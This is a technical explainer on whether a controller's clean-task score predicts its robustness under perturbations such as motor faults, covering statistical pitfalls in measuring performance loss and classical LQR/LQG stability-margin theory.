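# Whether a Controller's Robustness to Perturbation Tracks Its Performance in the Unperturbed Task

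## What the question asks

A controller is a rule that sets a machine's next action from its sensor readings, many times a second. Many robot controllers are now neural networks, which are trained rather than derived by hand from equations of motion. Engineers usually compare controllers by their scores in a clean test, where the machine is in good order and the surroundings are as planned. In service, motors wear, sensors drift and floors get wet. Robustness is the ability to keep working through such changes, and the question is whether controllers that score higher in the clean test are also more robust.

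Suppose a company must install one of two controllers on a four-legged delivery robot. (The numbers here are invented.) On a test course with an undamaged robot, controller A completes 95 of every 100 runs and controller B completes 90. The engineers then weaken one knee motor so that it delivers only 60% of the commanded torque, and repeat the test. A now completes 65 runs in 100 and B completes 72. B is therefore the better choice if the motor is weakened, but the company would have chosen A if it had run only the first test.

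### Where controllers and their scores come from

A controller repeatedly takes in an observation, such as joint angles or a camera image, and outputs an action, such as a torque for each motor. The action moves the robot, which changes the next observation. Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, built a controller for a 68 kg quadruped. The controller runs this loop 50 times a second, each time setting a target position for every joint and a stepping frequency. Machine-learning researchers call a controller a policy, and this report uses both words for the same thing.

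Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. The designer writes a reward, a number that the training program computes at every step. For a walking robot it might add points for matching the commanded speed and subtract points for wasted energy or a collision. Training then adjusts the network to raise the expected return, which *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, writes as

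$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t} r_t\right].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the length of the episode (one attempt at the task), and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The $\mathbb{E}$ matters most for robustness because it averages over the episodes that the controller generates in its training environment. A weak knee therefore affects the average only if the designer included weak knees in training.

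Imitation learning starts from recordings of an expert, often a person steering the robot by hand. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the network learns to output the action the expert took given the same observation. Training fits the expert's actions and doesn't directly optimise the outcome. Here too, the network has no example of how to walk with a damaged leg unless someone recorded a demonstration of it.

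The unperturbed score is the controller's average reward or success rate in the task as designed. Starting positions and random seeds usually still vary between unperturbed runs. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a robustness test for robot arms in simulation, uses 200 unperturbed episodes per controller, with five seeds for each of 40 tasks. The score is an average over only those conditions.

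### What counts as a perturbation

A perturbation is any change to the observations, actions, dynamics, surroundings or instructions that leaves the goal the same. If the goal changed too, a lower score might only mean that the task had become harder. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026), another test suite for robot policies, therefore requires every perturbation to preserve the instruction, the goal and the criteria for success. Chen and colleagues change the wording of the instruction but keep the goal and the program that checks for success. It also helps to know that the perturbed task is possible. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), which changes a robot arm's hardware setup, includes a condition only if some controller has solved it, if necessary with access to the details of the fault.

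One way to sort perturbations is by where they enter the loop:

- In the observation, the world is fine but the controller's picture of it is wrong. *LIBERO-RIG* does this by adding errors of 2 to 50 millimetres to the sensed position of the robot's hand.
- In the action, the machine does not carry out the command as given. The weak knee belongs here, and so do commands that arrive late or not at all.
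- In the dynamics, the machine carries out the command but its body responds differently. Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues (2026), in *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery*, make a simulated robot 1.2 to 1.6 times as heavy.
- In the surroundings, something outside the machine changes, such as the grip of the floor.
- In the instruction, the words change while the intended task does not. A typing error in "put the soup in the basket" is an example.

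These labels describe only where a perturbation first enters. A slippery floor soon alters the observations too, because the sensors register the robot's sliding. Researchers also classify perturbations differently. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit for testing reinforcement learning under disturbance, groups the robot's own dynamics and its workspace together as the environment.

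The other way to sort perturbations is by what produces them. Suppose the sensor that reports the angle of a robot's knee can be off by up to three degrees. With random noise, each reading is off by a new random amount, and the errors partly cancel. With a persistent fault, the sensor might read three degrees high at every step of the run. A worst-case adversary picks the most damaging error within the limit at each step. Gu and colleagues describe this last case as a game in which the opponent wins exactly what the controller loses. The case matters even without an actual attacker, because an engineer who wants a guarantee for every error up to three degrees has to plan for the worst one. A controller can keep the robot upright under random errors and still let it fall under an adversary's errors, even with the same three-degree limit.

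A fault is a perturbation caused by something breaking or wearing. Every fault is a perturbation, but a dim room or a reworded instruction is not a fault. Gravina and colleagues name the two hardware faults that research on walking robots mostly addresses: joints that lock, and motors that lose power partly or completely. For partial loss, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, multiply each command by a health value between 0 and 1:

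$$a^{\text{executed}} = h \cdot a^{\text{commanded}}.$$

The knee in the example has $h = 0.6$, so when the controller commands 10 newton-metres of torque, the knee produces 6. A controller without a fault detector can detect the shortfall only from how the leg moves.

The timing of a perturbation can also matter, because a knee that is weak from the start poses a different problem from one that gives way mid-stride. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), another set of robot-arm tests, separates changes fixed before the episode starts from changes that occur while the robot is working.

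The same terms apply to software. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions such as searching a database or calling another program. A software tool that stops responding is comparable to a dead motor. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) perturbs such agents by removing, adding or falsifying information in the user's request, the written procedures, the record of earlier steps or the descriptions of the software tools.

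### Perturbed score, drop and retention

The perturbed score is the same reward or success rate, measured under perturbation. Write $S_0$ for the unperturbed score and $S_p$ for the perturbed one. Two measures of loss follow:

$$\text{drop} = S_0 - S_p, \qquad \text{retention} = \frac{S_p}{S_0}.$$

Controller A drops 30 points and has a retention of 65/95, or 68%. Controller B drops 18 points and has a retention of 80%. The relative loss, which is one minus retention, is 32% for A and 20% for B.

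Official usage is closest to retention. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards institute's risk-management framework, adopts a definition of robustness as the ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". Taken literally, that definition can favour a bad controller. One that completes 40 runs on a healthy robot and 35 on a lame one has largely maintained its level of performance, even though that level is too low for the controller to be used. Chen and colleagues report retention alongside both absolute scores for similar reasons.

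### Three claims that sound alike

"Robustness tracks performance" can mean any of the following:

1. Better controllers tend to have higher perturbed scores.
2. Better controllers lose less.
3. The ranking of controllers survives the perturbation.

"Better" means a higher unperturbed score in all three. A tendency is hard to distinguish from a ranking with only two controllers, so the example now assumes the company trained five, with A and B scoring highest in the clean test. The numbers are still invented.

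| Controller | Unperturbed score | Score with weak motor | Drop | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 65 | 30 | 68% |
| B | 90 | 72 | 18 | 80% |
| C | 75 | 61 | 14 | 81% |
| D | 60 | 50 | 10 | 83% |
| E | 40 | 35 | 5 | 88% |

Controllers with higher unperturbed scores tend to have higher perturbed scores here. Spearman's rank correlation between the two columns of scores is 0.9, on a scale from −1 for exactly opposite orders to +1 for identical ones. But in every case, a controller with a higher unperturbed score loses more under perturbation, in both points and percentages. A and B also swap places in the ranking. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* calls this a ranking reversal, which means that the controller with the higher unperturbed score has the lower perturbed score.

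A little arithmetic shows how the claims hang together. A started 5 points ahead of B and lost 12 points more than B did, so it finished 7 behind. In general, A falls below B exactly when

$$\text{drop}_A - \text{drop}_B > S_{0,A} - S_{0,B},$$

that is, when A's extra loss is bigger than its head start. If the better controller in every pair loses no more than the other, no reversal can happen. And if no reversal happens anywhere, better controllers have higher perturbed scores. The implications do not run the other way. Had B completed 64 runs with the weak motor instead of 72, the ranking would have come through intact, and better controllers would still have lost more.

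The strongest of these claims is that the better controller in every pair loses less performance under perturbation. The weakest is that better controllers tend to have higher perturbed scores. Evidence for the weakest claim does not establish the strongest, and the unperturbed score may still be useful even if the strongest claim is false.

### The sign trap

If a paper reports "a positive correlation between performance and degradation", it means that better controllers lose more under perturbation. That is evidence against the idea that robustness tracks performance, although the word "positive" can make it sound like support. In the invented example, the rank correlation between unperturbed score and drop is +1, the strongest possible result against that idea.

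Researchers also disagree on which way to subtract. Chen and colleagues report the perturbed score minus the clean one, so a loss is a negative number. Under this convention, the same five controllers with the same scores give a correlation of −1.

| Quantity correlated with the unperturbed score | Rank correlation in the invented example | Sign that supports "robustness tracks performance" |
|---|---|---|
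| Perturbed score | +0.9 | positive |
| Drop (unperturbed minus perturbed) | +1 | negative |
| Change (perturbed minus unperturbed) | −1 | positive |
| Retention | −1 | positive |
| Relative loss | +1 | negative |

Xu and colleagues avoid the trap by flipping the sign before they compute anything. They correlate a model's general capability with negative degradation, so that a positive number means that more capable models degrade less. Where a paper takes no such step, the reader has to check what the second quantity counts before drawing anything from the coefficient. (The drop also contains the unperturbed score in its own formula, which brings statistical pitfalls of its own.)

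### Why it matters to someone choosing a controller

Testing controllers under perturbation takes much more work than testing them without it. Chen and colleagues' protocol, which runs in simulation, uses 200 clean episodes per controller and 13,200 perturbed ones to cover 22 perturbations at three strengths each. On a real robot, someone also has to weaken the motors and pick the robot up when it falls. If controllers ranked the same in both tests, a company could choose the best one from the clean test alone.

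A wrong choice can also be hard to undo. Jayasinghe and colleagues study controllers that engineers train under fault-free conditions and then freeze, because retraining a robot in the field, or letting it experiment there, is often unsafe or too expensive. Such a controller may never become more robust than it was when installed.

Someone who must install a single controller cares far more about the top of the ranking than about the overall trend. In the invented example, choosing by the clean test gives the wrong controller for a lame robot, even though the rank correlation is 0.9. With the weak motor, the chosen controller, A, completes 65 runs, while B would have completed 72. A controller drawn at random from the five would have completed about 57 on average, so using the clean test was still much better than using no test. A may also be the right choice for a robot that rarely goes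 lame.

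## How the choice of measure changes the answer

The drop is calculated from the unperturbed score, so correlating the two puts the same number on both sides. Medical statisticians often face this problem because doctors want to know whether the sickest patients gain most from a treatment. Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, recount that in many trials of blood-pressure drugs, patients with the highest initial pressure improved most, and researchers concluded that the drugs were more potent in them. The association disappeared under a more suitable analysis. The remedies from medical statistics also apply to controllers if the unperturbed test is treated as a patient's first visit and the perturbed test as the second.

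### Mathematical coupling

Mathematical coupling is a correlation that arises because one quantity is part of the calculation of the other. Write $x$ for the unperturbed score and $y$ for the perturbed score, so that the drop is $x-y$. Across a set of controllers, the covariance of the unperturbed score with the drop is

$$\operatorname{cov}(x,\,x-y) = \operatorname{var}(x) - \operatorname{cov}(x,y).$$

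The first term is always positive, whatever the perturbation does. Let $s_x$ and $s_y$ be the standard deviations of the two scores and $r$ the correlation between them. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations of $x$ and $x-y$ gives

$$\operatorname{corr}(x,\,x-y) = \frac{s_x - r\,s_y}{\sqrt{s_x^2 + s_y^2 - 2r\,s_x s_y}}.$$

If the two scores are unrelated ($r=0$) and equally spread out ($s_x=s_y$), the formula reduces to $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about +0.71. Lega, Cattaneo and Costantini (2022) demonstrate this in *How to Test the Association Between Baseline Performance Level* with two columns of 50 random numbers. The columns correlated at −0.04 with each other, but the first correlated at 0.67 with the difference between them (p < 0.001 on a standard significance test; the sign depends on the order of subtraction).

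Zero is therefore the wrong null value for a correlation with the drop. If the two scores have equal spreads, the null value is $\sqrt{(1-r)/2}$, where $r$ is the correlation between them. This is 0.50 when $r = 0.5$ and 0.22 when $r = 0.9$. Because these values are positive, coupling biases the evidence towards the conclusion that good controllers are fragile.

I wouldn't call the 0.71 false. If perturbed scores are unrelated to clean ones, the controllers with the best clean scores will tend to lose the most under perturbation. But because unrelated scores are enough to produce that pattern, it isn't evidence that whatever makes a controller good in the clean test also makes it fragile.

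### Regression to the mean

Noise in test scores has a similar effect. Suppose ten controllers each have a true success rate of 80% on clean runs, and each is tested on 50 runs. By luck alone, the best will score about 88% and the worst about 71%. If a weak motor then lowers every controller's true success rate by 20 points, they will all score near 60% on a new test. The controller that first scored highest will seem to have lost 28 points and the one that scored lowest 11, although the fault affected them equally. This is regression to the mean. It happens because an extreme first score is partly luck, which doesn't carry over to the next test.

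The size of the effect depends on $k$, the share of the variance in clean scores that is noise. If $b$ is the true slope of the drop against the clean score, the slope that researchers expect to observe is

$$b_{\text{observed}} = b\,(1-k) + k.$$

Lega and colleagues call 40% noise "not uncommon" in their field, brain stimulation. That much noise makes a true relation of almost zero appear to be about 0.39.

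$k$ is easy to estimate for success rates because their noise depends mainly on the number of runs. Over 200 runs, a controller with a true success rate of 80% has a standard error of about 2.8 points. Noise then makes up only 2% of the variance if the success rates of the controllers being compared have a standard deviation of 20 points, but half if the controllers are nearly identical and the standard deviation is 4 points.

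Splitting the controllers into strong and weak halves by clean score doesn't help. When Lega and colleagues split their random numbers this way, the "low performers" improved significantly and the "high performers" declined.

### Remedies from medical statistics

The best-known remedy is Oldham's method, which the statistician P. D. Oldham proposed in 1962. Instead of correlating the drop with the clean score, one correlates it with the average of the clean and perturbed scores. The algebra is short:

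$$\operatorname{cov}\!\left(x-y,\ \tfrac{x+y}{2}\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\operatorname{var}(x) - \operatorname{var}(y)\right].$$

Oldham's method gives zero exactly when the controllers' scores are equally spread out with and without the perturbation. It therefore tests whether the perturbation narrows the spread, as happens when better controllers lose more, or widens it.

One can also compare the two variances directly, as Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues (2022) prefer to do. *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* defends the rule that most stroke patients recover a roughly fixed share of the movement they have lost, against critics who attribute the evidence for it to coupling. In three sets of patient data, the variance at follow-up was 39%, 13% and 7% of the variance at the start. Coupling alone would leave the two variances equal,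 so a real effect was narrowing the spread.

The five invented controllers from the delivery-robot example pass the same check, so the better controllers in that example do lose more. The standard deviation is 22.5 points for their clean scores and 14.5 for their weak-motor scores. The correlation between clean score and drop is 0.91, compared with about 0.14 from coupling alone, and Oldham's method gives a correlation of 0.86.

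Oldham's method can also mislead. Chiolero and colleagues simulated the body-mass index of 500 children in whom the true correlation between starting value and later change was +0.6, and in most scenarios the method did not recover that figure. One reason is that it estimates the correlation of the change with the midpoint of the two values rather than with the starting value. Another is that any extra spread in the second set of scores looks like an effect of the first. If controllers differ a lot in how they respond to a fault, for reasons unrelated to their clean scores, the perturbed scores spread out and better controllers wrongly appear to lose less. Noise can have the same effect, and a fault that pushes success rates towards the middle makes them noisier. Over 50 runs, the standard error is about 3 points for a success rate near 95% and about 7 points for one near 50%.

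A third remedy is to measure $x$ twice on separate episodes, using the first clean score to compare the controllers and the second to calculate the drop. A lucky first test then no longer inflates the drop. Noise in the first score still pulls the correlation towards zero, and the coupling between the true scores remains. In medicine, a repeat measurement taken soon after the first may share its errors. This is less of a problem in robot simulators, where new random seeds easily give new starting conditions.

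If researchers know the noise share $k$, they can also solve the slope formula above for $b$. This correction, developed by the statistician Nils Blomqvist, gave the right answer on average in Chiolero and colleagues' simulations, but only when the estimate of $k$ was accurate.

Measuring the loss as a percentage has the same problem. *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value* (Tu, 2016) shows that when the scores before and after are unrelated but have equal means and spreads, the percentage loss again has an expected correlation of about 0.71 with the starting value. Tu proposes comparing the coefficients of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) of the scores before and after. If every controller lost the same percentage, the mean and standard deviation would both shrink by that percentage, and their ratio would stay the same.

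The correction can reverse a conclusion. In one of Tu's examples, surgeons treated 47 gum lesions, and the percentage improvement correlated with initial depth at 0.354. The correct null value for those data was 0.63, and 0.354 is significantly below it, so deeper lesions had improved by a smaller percentage. Testing the same correlation against zero gives a significant result in the opposite direction, that deeper lesions improved by a larger percentage.

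### Floors and ceilings

None of these remedies accounts for the limits on a success rate, which can't go below 0 or above 100. A controller that completes 10 runs in 100 can lose at most 10 points. If a fault is so severe that every controller scores zero, each controller's drop equals its clean score, and the correlation between drop and clean score is exactly +1. Oldham's method also gives +1, even though such a test can't show which controller is more robust.

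A clean test that is too easy causes the opposite problem. If all the controllers score between 98 and 100 on a healthy robot and between 55 and 90 on a lame one, the clean ranking is mostly luck. Because the perturbed scores are far more spread out, Oldham's method returns a strongly negative correlation, which could be mistaken for evidence that better controllers lose less performance under perturbation.

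Weak controllers can also fail to reach the point where the fault occurs. *MAGMA-Bench* (Bernat, Grard and colleagues, 2026) tests language models that direct one to three simulated robots through long missions. Failures, such as a missed grasp, are scheduled for particular stages of a mission. Each occurs only if the model reaches that stage and uses the relevant skill, so a model that gets stuck at the start never encounters it.

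*ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) compares models that predict where road users will move next. These models are not controllers, but the same measurement problem applies. Navarro and colleagues rank the models once by accuracy relative to a deliberately naive baseline, which has no map and no knowledge of other traffic, and once by how well they keep their own accuracy under changed conditions. The two rankings are close to inverses. They warn that a weak predictor may degrade little "simply because it had little to lose".

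Their results also show that percentage and absolute increases in error can rank two models in opposite orders. In one test, they removed the irrelevant road users from the scenes that had the most of them. The naive model's error in predicting the final position rose from 11.4 to 12.8 metres, or by 12%. The error of Wayformer, the most accurate model, rose from 2.4 to 2.9 metres, or by 21%. All four stronger models got worse by a larger percentage than the naive one, but by fewer metres.

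Success rates have the same ambiguity, because the same results can be reported as failure rates. In the delivery-robot example, controller A keeps 68% of its successes, but its failures increase sevenfold, from 5 to 35. Controller E's failures increase by only 8%, from 60 to 65.

### Drop, retention and Conditional Robustness

Drop and retention agreed about all five of those controllers. They need not agree. Suppose the company tests two more controllers, F and G, on the same 100 courses, once with a healthy robot and once with a weak motor. (These numbers are invented too.)

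| Measure | F | G | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed score | 90 | 40 | |
| Perturbed score | 70 | 28 | F |
| Drop | 20 | 12 | G |
| Retention | 78% | 70% | F |
| Courses completed in both tests | 68 | 20 | |
| Conditional Robustness | 76% | 50% | F |

G loses fewer points because it scored lower in the unperturbed task. F keeps a larger share of its successes and completes far more courses with the weak motor, so it is the better choice for a robot with that fault.

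Conditional Robustness is the measure that Bernat and colleagues use in *MAGMA-Bench*. It counts only tasks that the controller solved when clean:

$$\mathrm{CR}_p = \frac{\sum_{e} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\,y_e^{\text{clean}} = 1 \ \text{and}\ y_e^{p} = 1\,\right]}{\sum_{e} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\,y_e^{\text{clean}} = 1\,\right]}.$$

Here $e$ runs over the tasks, $y_e^{\text{clean}}$ is 1 if the controller solves task $e$ without the perturbation, and $y_e^{p}$ is 1 if it solves the task under perturbation $p$. $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. G completed 28 courses with the weak motor, including 8 it had failed with a healthy robot. Those 8 raise its Retention but are excluded from its Conditional Robustness.

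One drawback of the measure is that it scores controllers on different sets of courses. F is scored on 90 courses, and G only on the 40 it could complete, which are probably the easier ones. Bernat and colleagues therefore insist on reading the figure together with the success rate. In their results, Qwen3-4B, a small open model they had fine-tuned for these missions, was compared with two frontier models. Of the missions it completed without interruptions, it still completed a higher share under interruptions than either frontier model did. However, it completed fewer interrupted missions overall than one of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

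The second drawback is that Conditional Robustness can make an inconsistent controller look fragile. If a controller has a 60% chance of success on every task and a perturbation has no effect, its retention will be about 100%, but its Conditional Robustness will be about 60%, because on any second attempt it will fail about 40% of the tasks it passed the first time. Running the clean test twice and computing the same ratio between the two runs shows how much of the loss comes from inconsistency.

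### Which controllers go into the correlation

Researchers choose the set of controllers over which they compute a correlation. They may train one algorithm several times with different random seeds, save checkpoints during a single training run, or collect controllers that different teams built with different methods and data. These sets can give different correlations for the same task and fault.

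Seeds of one algorithm usually have similar clean scores, so noise makes up much of the variation between them. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) gives an example from classification, where the mix of data sources changed between training and use. Across five seeds, worst-group accuracy before the change was not strongly correlated with worst-group accuracy after it, though five runs are too few to settle the question. Checkpoints of one run differ far more in clean score because early ones can barely do the task. Across these checkpoints, nearly any measure of skill will rise along with the clean score.

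Pooling controllers from different training methods can reverse the correlation between clean and perturbed scores. Suppose three controllers from an old method score 50, 55 and 60 on a healthy robot and 40, 37 and 34 on a lame one. Three from a newer method, with more varied training data, score 80, 85 and 90 on the healthy robot and 70, 67 and 64 on the lame one. The correlation is +0.91 across all six controllers but −1 within each method. An engineer who wants the best performance on the lame robot should choose the method with the higher clean scores, and then the controller from that method with the lowest clean score.

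Including a few weak controllers can turn a negative correlation between clean and perturbed scores into a positive one. Four good controllers with clean scores of 88, 90, 92 and 94 and perturbed scores of 70, 66, 69 and 63 have a Pearson correlation of −0.73. Adding two poor controllers, whose scores fall from 10 to 5 and from 15 to 9 under perturbation, changes the correlation to +0.99, although the choice among the four good ones is the same as before. Spearman's rank correlation is less sensitive to the poor controllers' extreme scores, but it also changes sign, from −0.80 to +0.49.

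### The fitted line from image classification

Researchers in image classification had this debate some years before those in robotics. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) took 204 models built for ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, and tested them on new, unaltered photographs. They plotted each model's accuracy on the new photographs against its accuracy on the original test, and the models with no special robustness training fell almost exactly on a line.

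The line gave them a way to separate robustness from general skill. Their example has one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is better on the new images, but only slightly, given its large lead on the old ones. Taori and colleagues therefore defined effective robustness as the distance from the line:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f)).$$

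Here $\text{acc}_1$ is model $f$'s accuracy on the original test, $\text{acc}_2$ is its accuracy on the new images, and $\beta$ is the new-image accuracy that the line predicts from $\text{acc}_1$. If the line predicted 70% for the first model, its effective robustness would be 5 points.

A model with high effective robustness isn't necessarily worth using. On one test of nearby video frames, models trained to resist adversarial changes to the image were on average 6.7 points above the line, but they were 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the same kind of model without that training. Effective robustness also can't show whether models with higher clean accuracy lose less accuracy under perturbation, because fitting the line removes the trend with clean accuracy and each model is compared only with others of similar clean accuracy.

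Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) extended the finding in *Accuracy on the Line* to more than 3,000 trained models and to satellite images, wildlife photographs and other data. They stretched both axes so that a gain near 100% counts for more than the same gain near 50%, which made the lines straighter. For 1,060 models that classify small everyday images, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on a rebuilt test set. Changing the model's settings, the amount of training data or the length of training moved models along the line.

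This is strong evidence that better models tend to have higher scores under those shifts. It doesn't show that their scores drop less, because that depends on the slope. If the drop is measured in points, a slope below 1 means that better models' scores drop more. Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. Among models with 95% accuracy on breast tissue slides from familiar hospitals, accuracy on slides from a hospital that was not in the training data ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. For wildlife photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models that weren't.

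Later work has found more cases where the line fails, and some of the reasons:

- Training data can shift the line. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) fits separate lines to models trained on ImageNet and on YFCC, a collection of photographs from the web. A model's effective robustness then depends partly on whose test counts as the clean one.
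- Models can rely on shortcuts, such as a background that happens to go with a label. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) finds that with such shortcuts in the data, the line bends into a moon-shaped curve.
- Shortcuts combined with wrong labels can turn the line downwards. In an experiment with coloured digits in *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), this happened when networks fitted the wrong labels exactly. Stopping the training early restored the upward line.

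Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, showed that in real data, too, models with higher clean scores can be less robust. They point out that researchers who select models by clean score will then miss the most robust ones and never see this pattern.

Averaging over test images can also hide such a trend. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined models that detect abnormalities in chest X-rays. On 71,433 images from a new source, the models' accuracy had a correlation of +0.86 with their accuracy on the familiar sources, but on a subset of 55,000 of those images, the correlation was −0.60. An algorithm had searched for the subset with the most negative correlation, so the result could have been an artifact of the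 search, but Salaudeen and colleagues checked it on models that the search had not used. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong showed a weak one, so difficulty alone does not explain the negative correlation. The share of images in such a subset varies, and was only about 6% of the new images in one dataset of drawings and photographs.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* goes further and argues that the line appears because popular tests leave out the harmful shifts they are supposed to measure. Averaging over many kinds of perturbation creates an equivalent risk for controllers. A benchmark with twenty mild visual changes and two motor faults could show a strong positive correlation overall even if the controllers with the best unperturbed scores do worst on the motor faults. Anyone concerned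 about motor faults needs the correlation for those two faults alone.

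## Theory from control engineering: when optimal feedback is fragile

A correlation describes only the controllers that researchers have tested. For simple systems, engineers can use control theory to calculate which controller has the best possible unperturbed score, and then how much change it tolerates. That tolerance depends heavily on what the controller can measure.

### Feedback loops and stability margins

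Engineers call the machine being controlled the plant. The plant and the controller form a feedback loop, which can correct errors or amplify them.

Suppose an engineer cuts the loop where the command enters the motor and injects a small sine wave there. The wave passes through the plant, the sensor and the controller, and returns to the cut with a different size and timing. The loop gain $L(j\omega)$ is a complex number that represents both changes at frequency $\omega$. Under the usual sign convention, $L=-1$ means that the wave returns unchanged. If the engineer then closed the loop, the oscillation would sustain itself.

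Stability margins measure how far a loop is from that condition. The gain margin is the range of factors by which the loop gain can change before the loop becomes unstable. For example, the weak knee with a health value of 0.6 multiplies the gain by 0.6. The phase margin is how far the timing can shift before the loop becomes unstable, measured in degrees of a cycle. If the critical oscillation has two cycles per second, a phase margin of 60 degrees allows an extra delay of about 83 milliseconds.

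Engineers have long used stability margins to allow for faults. Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans (1980), in *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs*, quote US military specifications that require these margins in aircraft, partly to allow for ageing, wear and the failure of noncritical parts. But a margin only indicates how large a perturbation must be before the score collapses. The loop can still perform badly under smaller perturbations, even though it remains stable.

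### The linear-quadratic regulator

The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) is the optimal controller for a linear plant whose full state the sensors measure. The state $x$ contains everything needed to predict the plant's motion, such as all positions and velocities. For a plant $\dot{x} = Ax + Bu$ with command $u$, the LQR minimises

$$J = \int_0^\infty \left(x^\top Q x + u^\top R u\right) dt.$$

The matrix $Q$ sets the penalty on error and $R$ the penalty on effort. A low cost $J$ corresponds to a high score on the unperturbed task. The optimal controller multiplies the state by a fixed matrix of gains.

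In 1964 Rudolf Kalman proved that, with one input, the optimal loop satisfies

$$|1 + L(j\omega)| \ge 1 \quad \text{at every frequency } \omega,$$

so $L$ never comes closer than a distance of 1 to the dangerous point $-1$. Both guaranteed margins follow from this by geometry:

- If the gain changes by a factor $m$, the loop reaches the edge of instability when $mL=-1$, that is, when $L=-1/m$. For every $m$ above one half, the point $-1/m$ lies inside the circle that $L$ cannot enter. The gain can therefore fall almost to half its value or rise without limit.
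- A pure phase shift is dangerous only where $L$ has size 1. Any point of size 1 that is also at least 1 away from $-1$ lies at least 60 degrees from it around the circle. The phase can therefore shift by up to 60 degrees either way.

With several inputs, the same margins hold if the gains of all inputs change at once, or if their phases do, under two conditions given by Lehtomaki and colleagues. First, $R$ must be diagonal, so that the cost penalises each motor's effort separately. Second, either $Q$ must be positive definite, so that it penalises every possible error, or every mode of the uncontrolled plant must either grow or decay. If $R$ is not diagonal, the guarantee applies at a point inside the controller instead of at the motors. Lehtomaki and colleagues construct a two-input LQR with a non-diagonal $R$ and an arbitrarily small gain margin.

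Here an optimal controller is robust in a way that stable controllers in general are not. In another of Lehtomaki and colleagues' examples, a simple controller for two strongly coupled motors feeds each measurement back to its own motor. Each loop on its own tolerates any increase in gain. But if 8% of the first motor's command leaks into the second with the sign reversed, the system reaches the edge of instability. An LQR for the same plant responds at the same speed and stays stable however large that leak becomes. Tests that weaken one motor at a time would not reveal this difference.

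### Doyle's counterexample

Few machines measure their full state. A linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller therefore adds a Kalman filter, which estimates the state from noisy sensors. The filter runs a model of the plant alongside the real one and corrects its estimate whenever the predicted and actual readings differ. The controller then applies the LQR gains to the estimate. If the plant is linear and the noise is Gaussian, no other controller has a lower average cost.

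In 1978 the control theorist John Doyle published an example in which this optimal controller has almost no margin. The plant has two states:

$$\dot{x} = \begin{bmatrix}1 & 1\\ 0 & 1\end{bmatrix}x + \begin{bmatrix}0\\1\end{bmatrix}u + \begin{bmatrix}1\\1\end{bmatrix}w, \qquad y = x_1 + v.$$

Here $w$ is random disturbance of intensity $\sigma$, and $v$ is sensor noise of intensity 1. The cost is the average of $q(x_1+x_2)^2 + u^2$, so a larger $q$ demands tighter control. Without control, the plant is unstable. The optimal command is $u = -f(\hat{x}_1+\hat{x}_2)$, where hats mark estimates, and the filter corrects both estimates at a rate of $d$ times the difference between $y$ and $\hat{x}_1$. The two gains are

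$$f = 2+\sqrt{4+q}, \qquad d = 2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}.$$

Now let the motor deliver $m$ times the commanded input, while the filter's model still contains a factor of 1. The plant and filter together have four states, and their stability depends on the polynomial

$$s^4 + (d+f-4)s^3 + (df-2d-2f+6)s^2 + \left[d+f-4+2(m-1)df\right]s + \left[1+(1-m)df\right].$$

The loop can be stable only if all the coefficients are positive. The gain error $m$ appears in the last two, which gives two conditions:

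$$d+f-4+2(m-1)df > 0, \qquad 1+(1-m)df > 0.$$

For $q=\sigma=60$, both gains equal 10. The first condition becomes $16+200(m-1)>0$, or $m>0.92$, and the second becomes $1+100(1-m)>0$, or $m<1.01$. The complete stability test raises the lower limit to about 0.93. With the optimal controller, a motor 2% stronger than specified would exceed the upper limit and make the system unstable.

The estimator is responsible. If the sensors measured both states, the same plant with the same gain $f$ would be stable for every $m$ above $2/f$, or 0.2. Keeping $\sigma$ at 60 and raising $q$ moves the limits in opposite directions:

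| $q$ | $f$ | Stable range of $m$, full state measured | Stable range of $m$, with the estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | above 0.4 | 0.91 to 1.02 |
| 60 | 10 | above 0.2 | 0.93 to 1.01 |
| 2,300 | 50 | above 0.04 | 0.95 to 1.002 |
| 248,000 | 500 | above 0.004 | 0.95 to 1.0002 |

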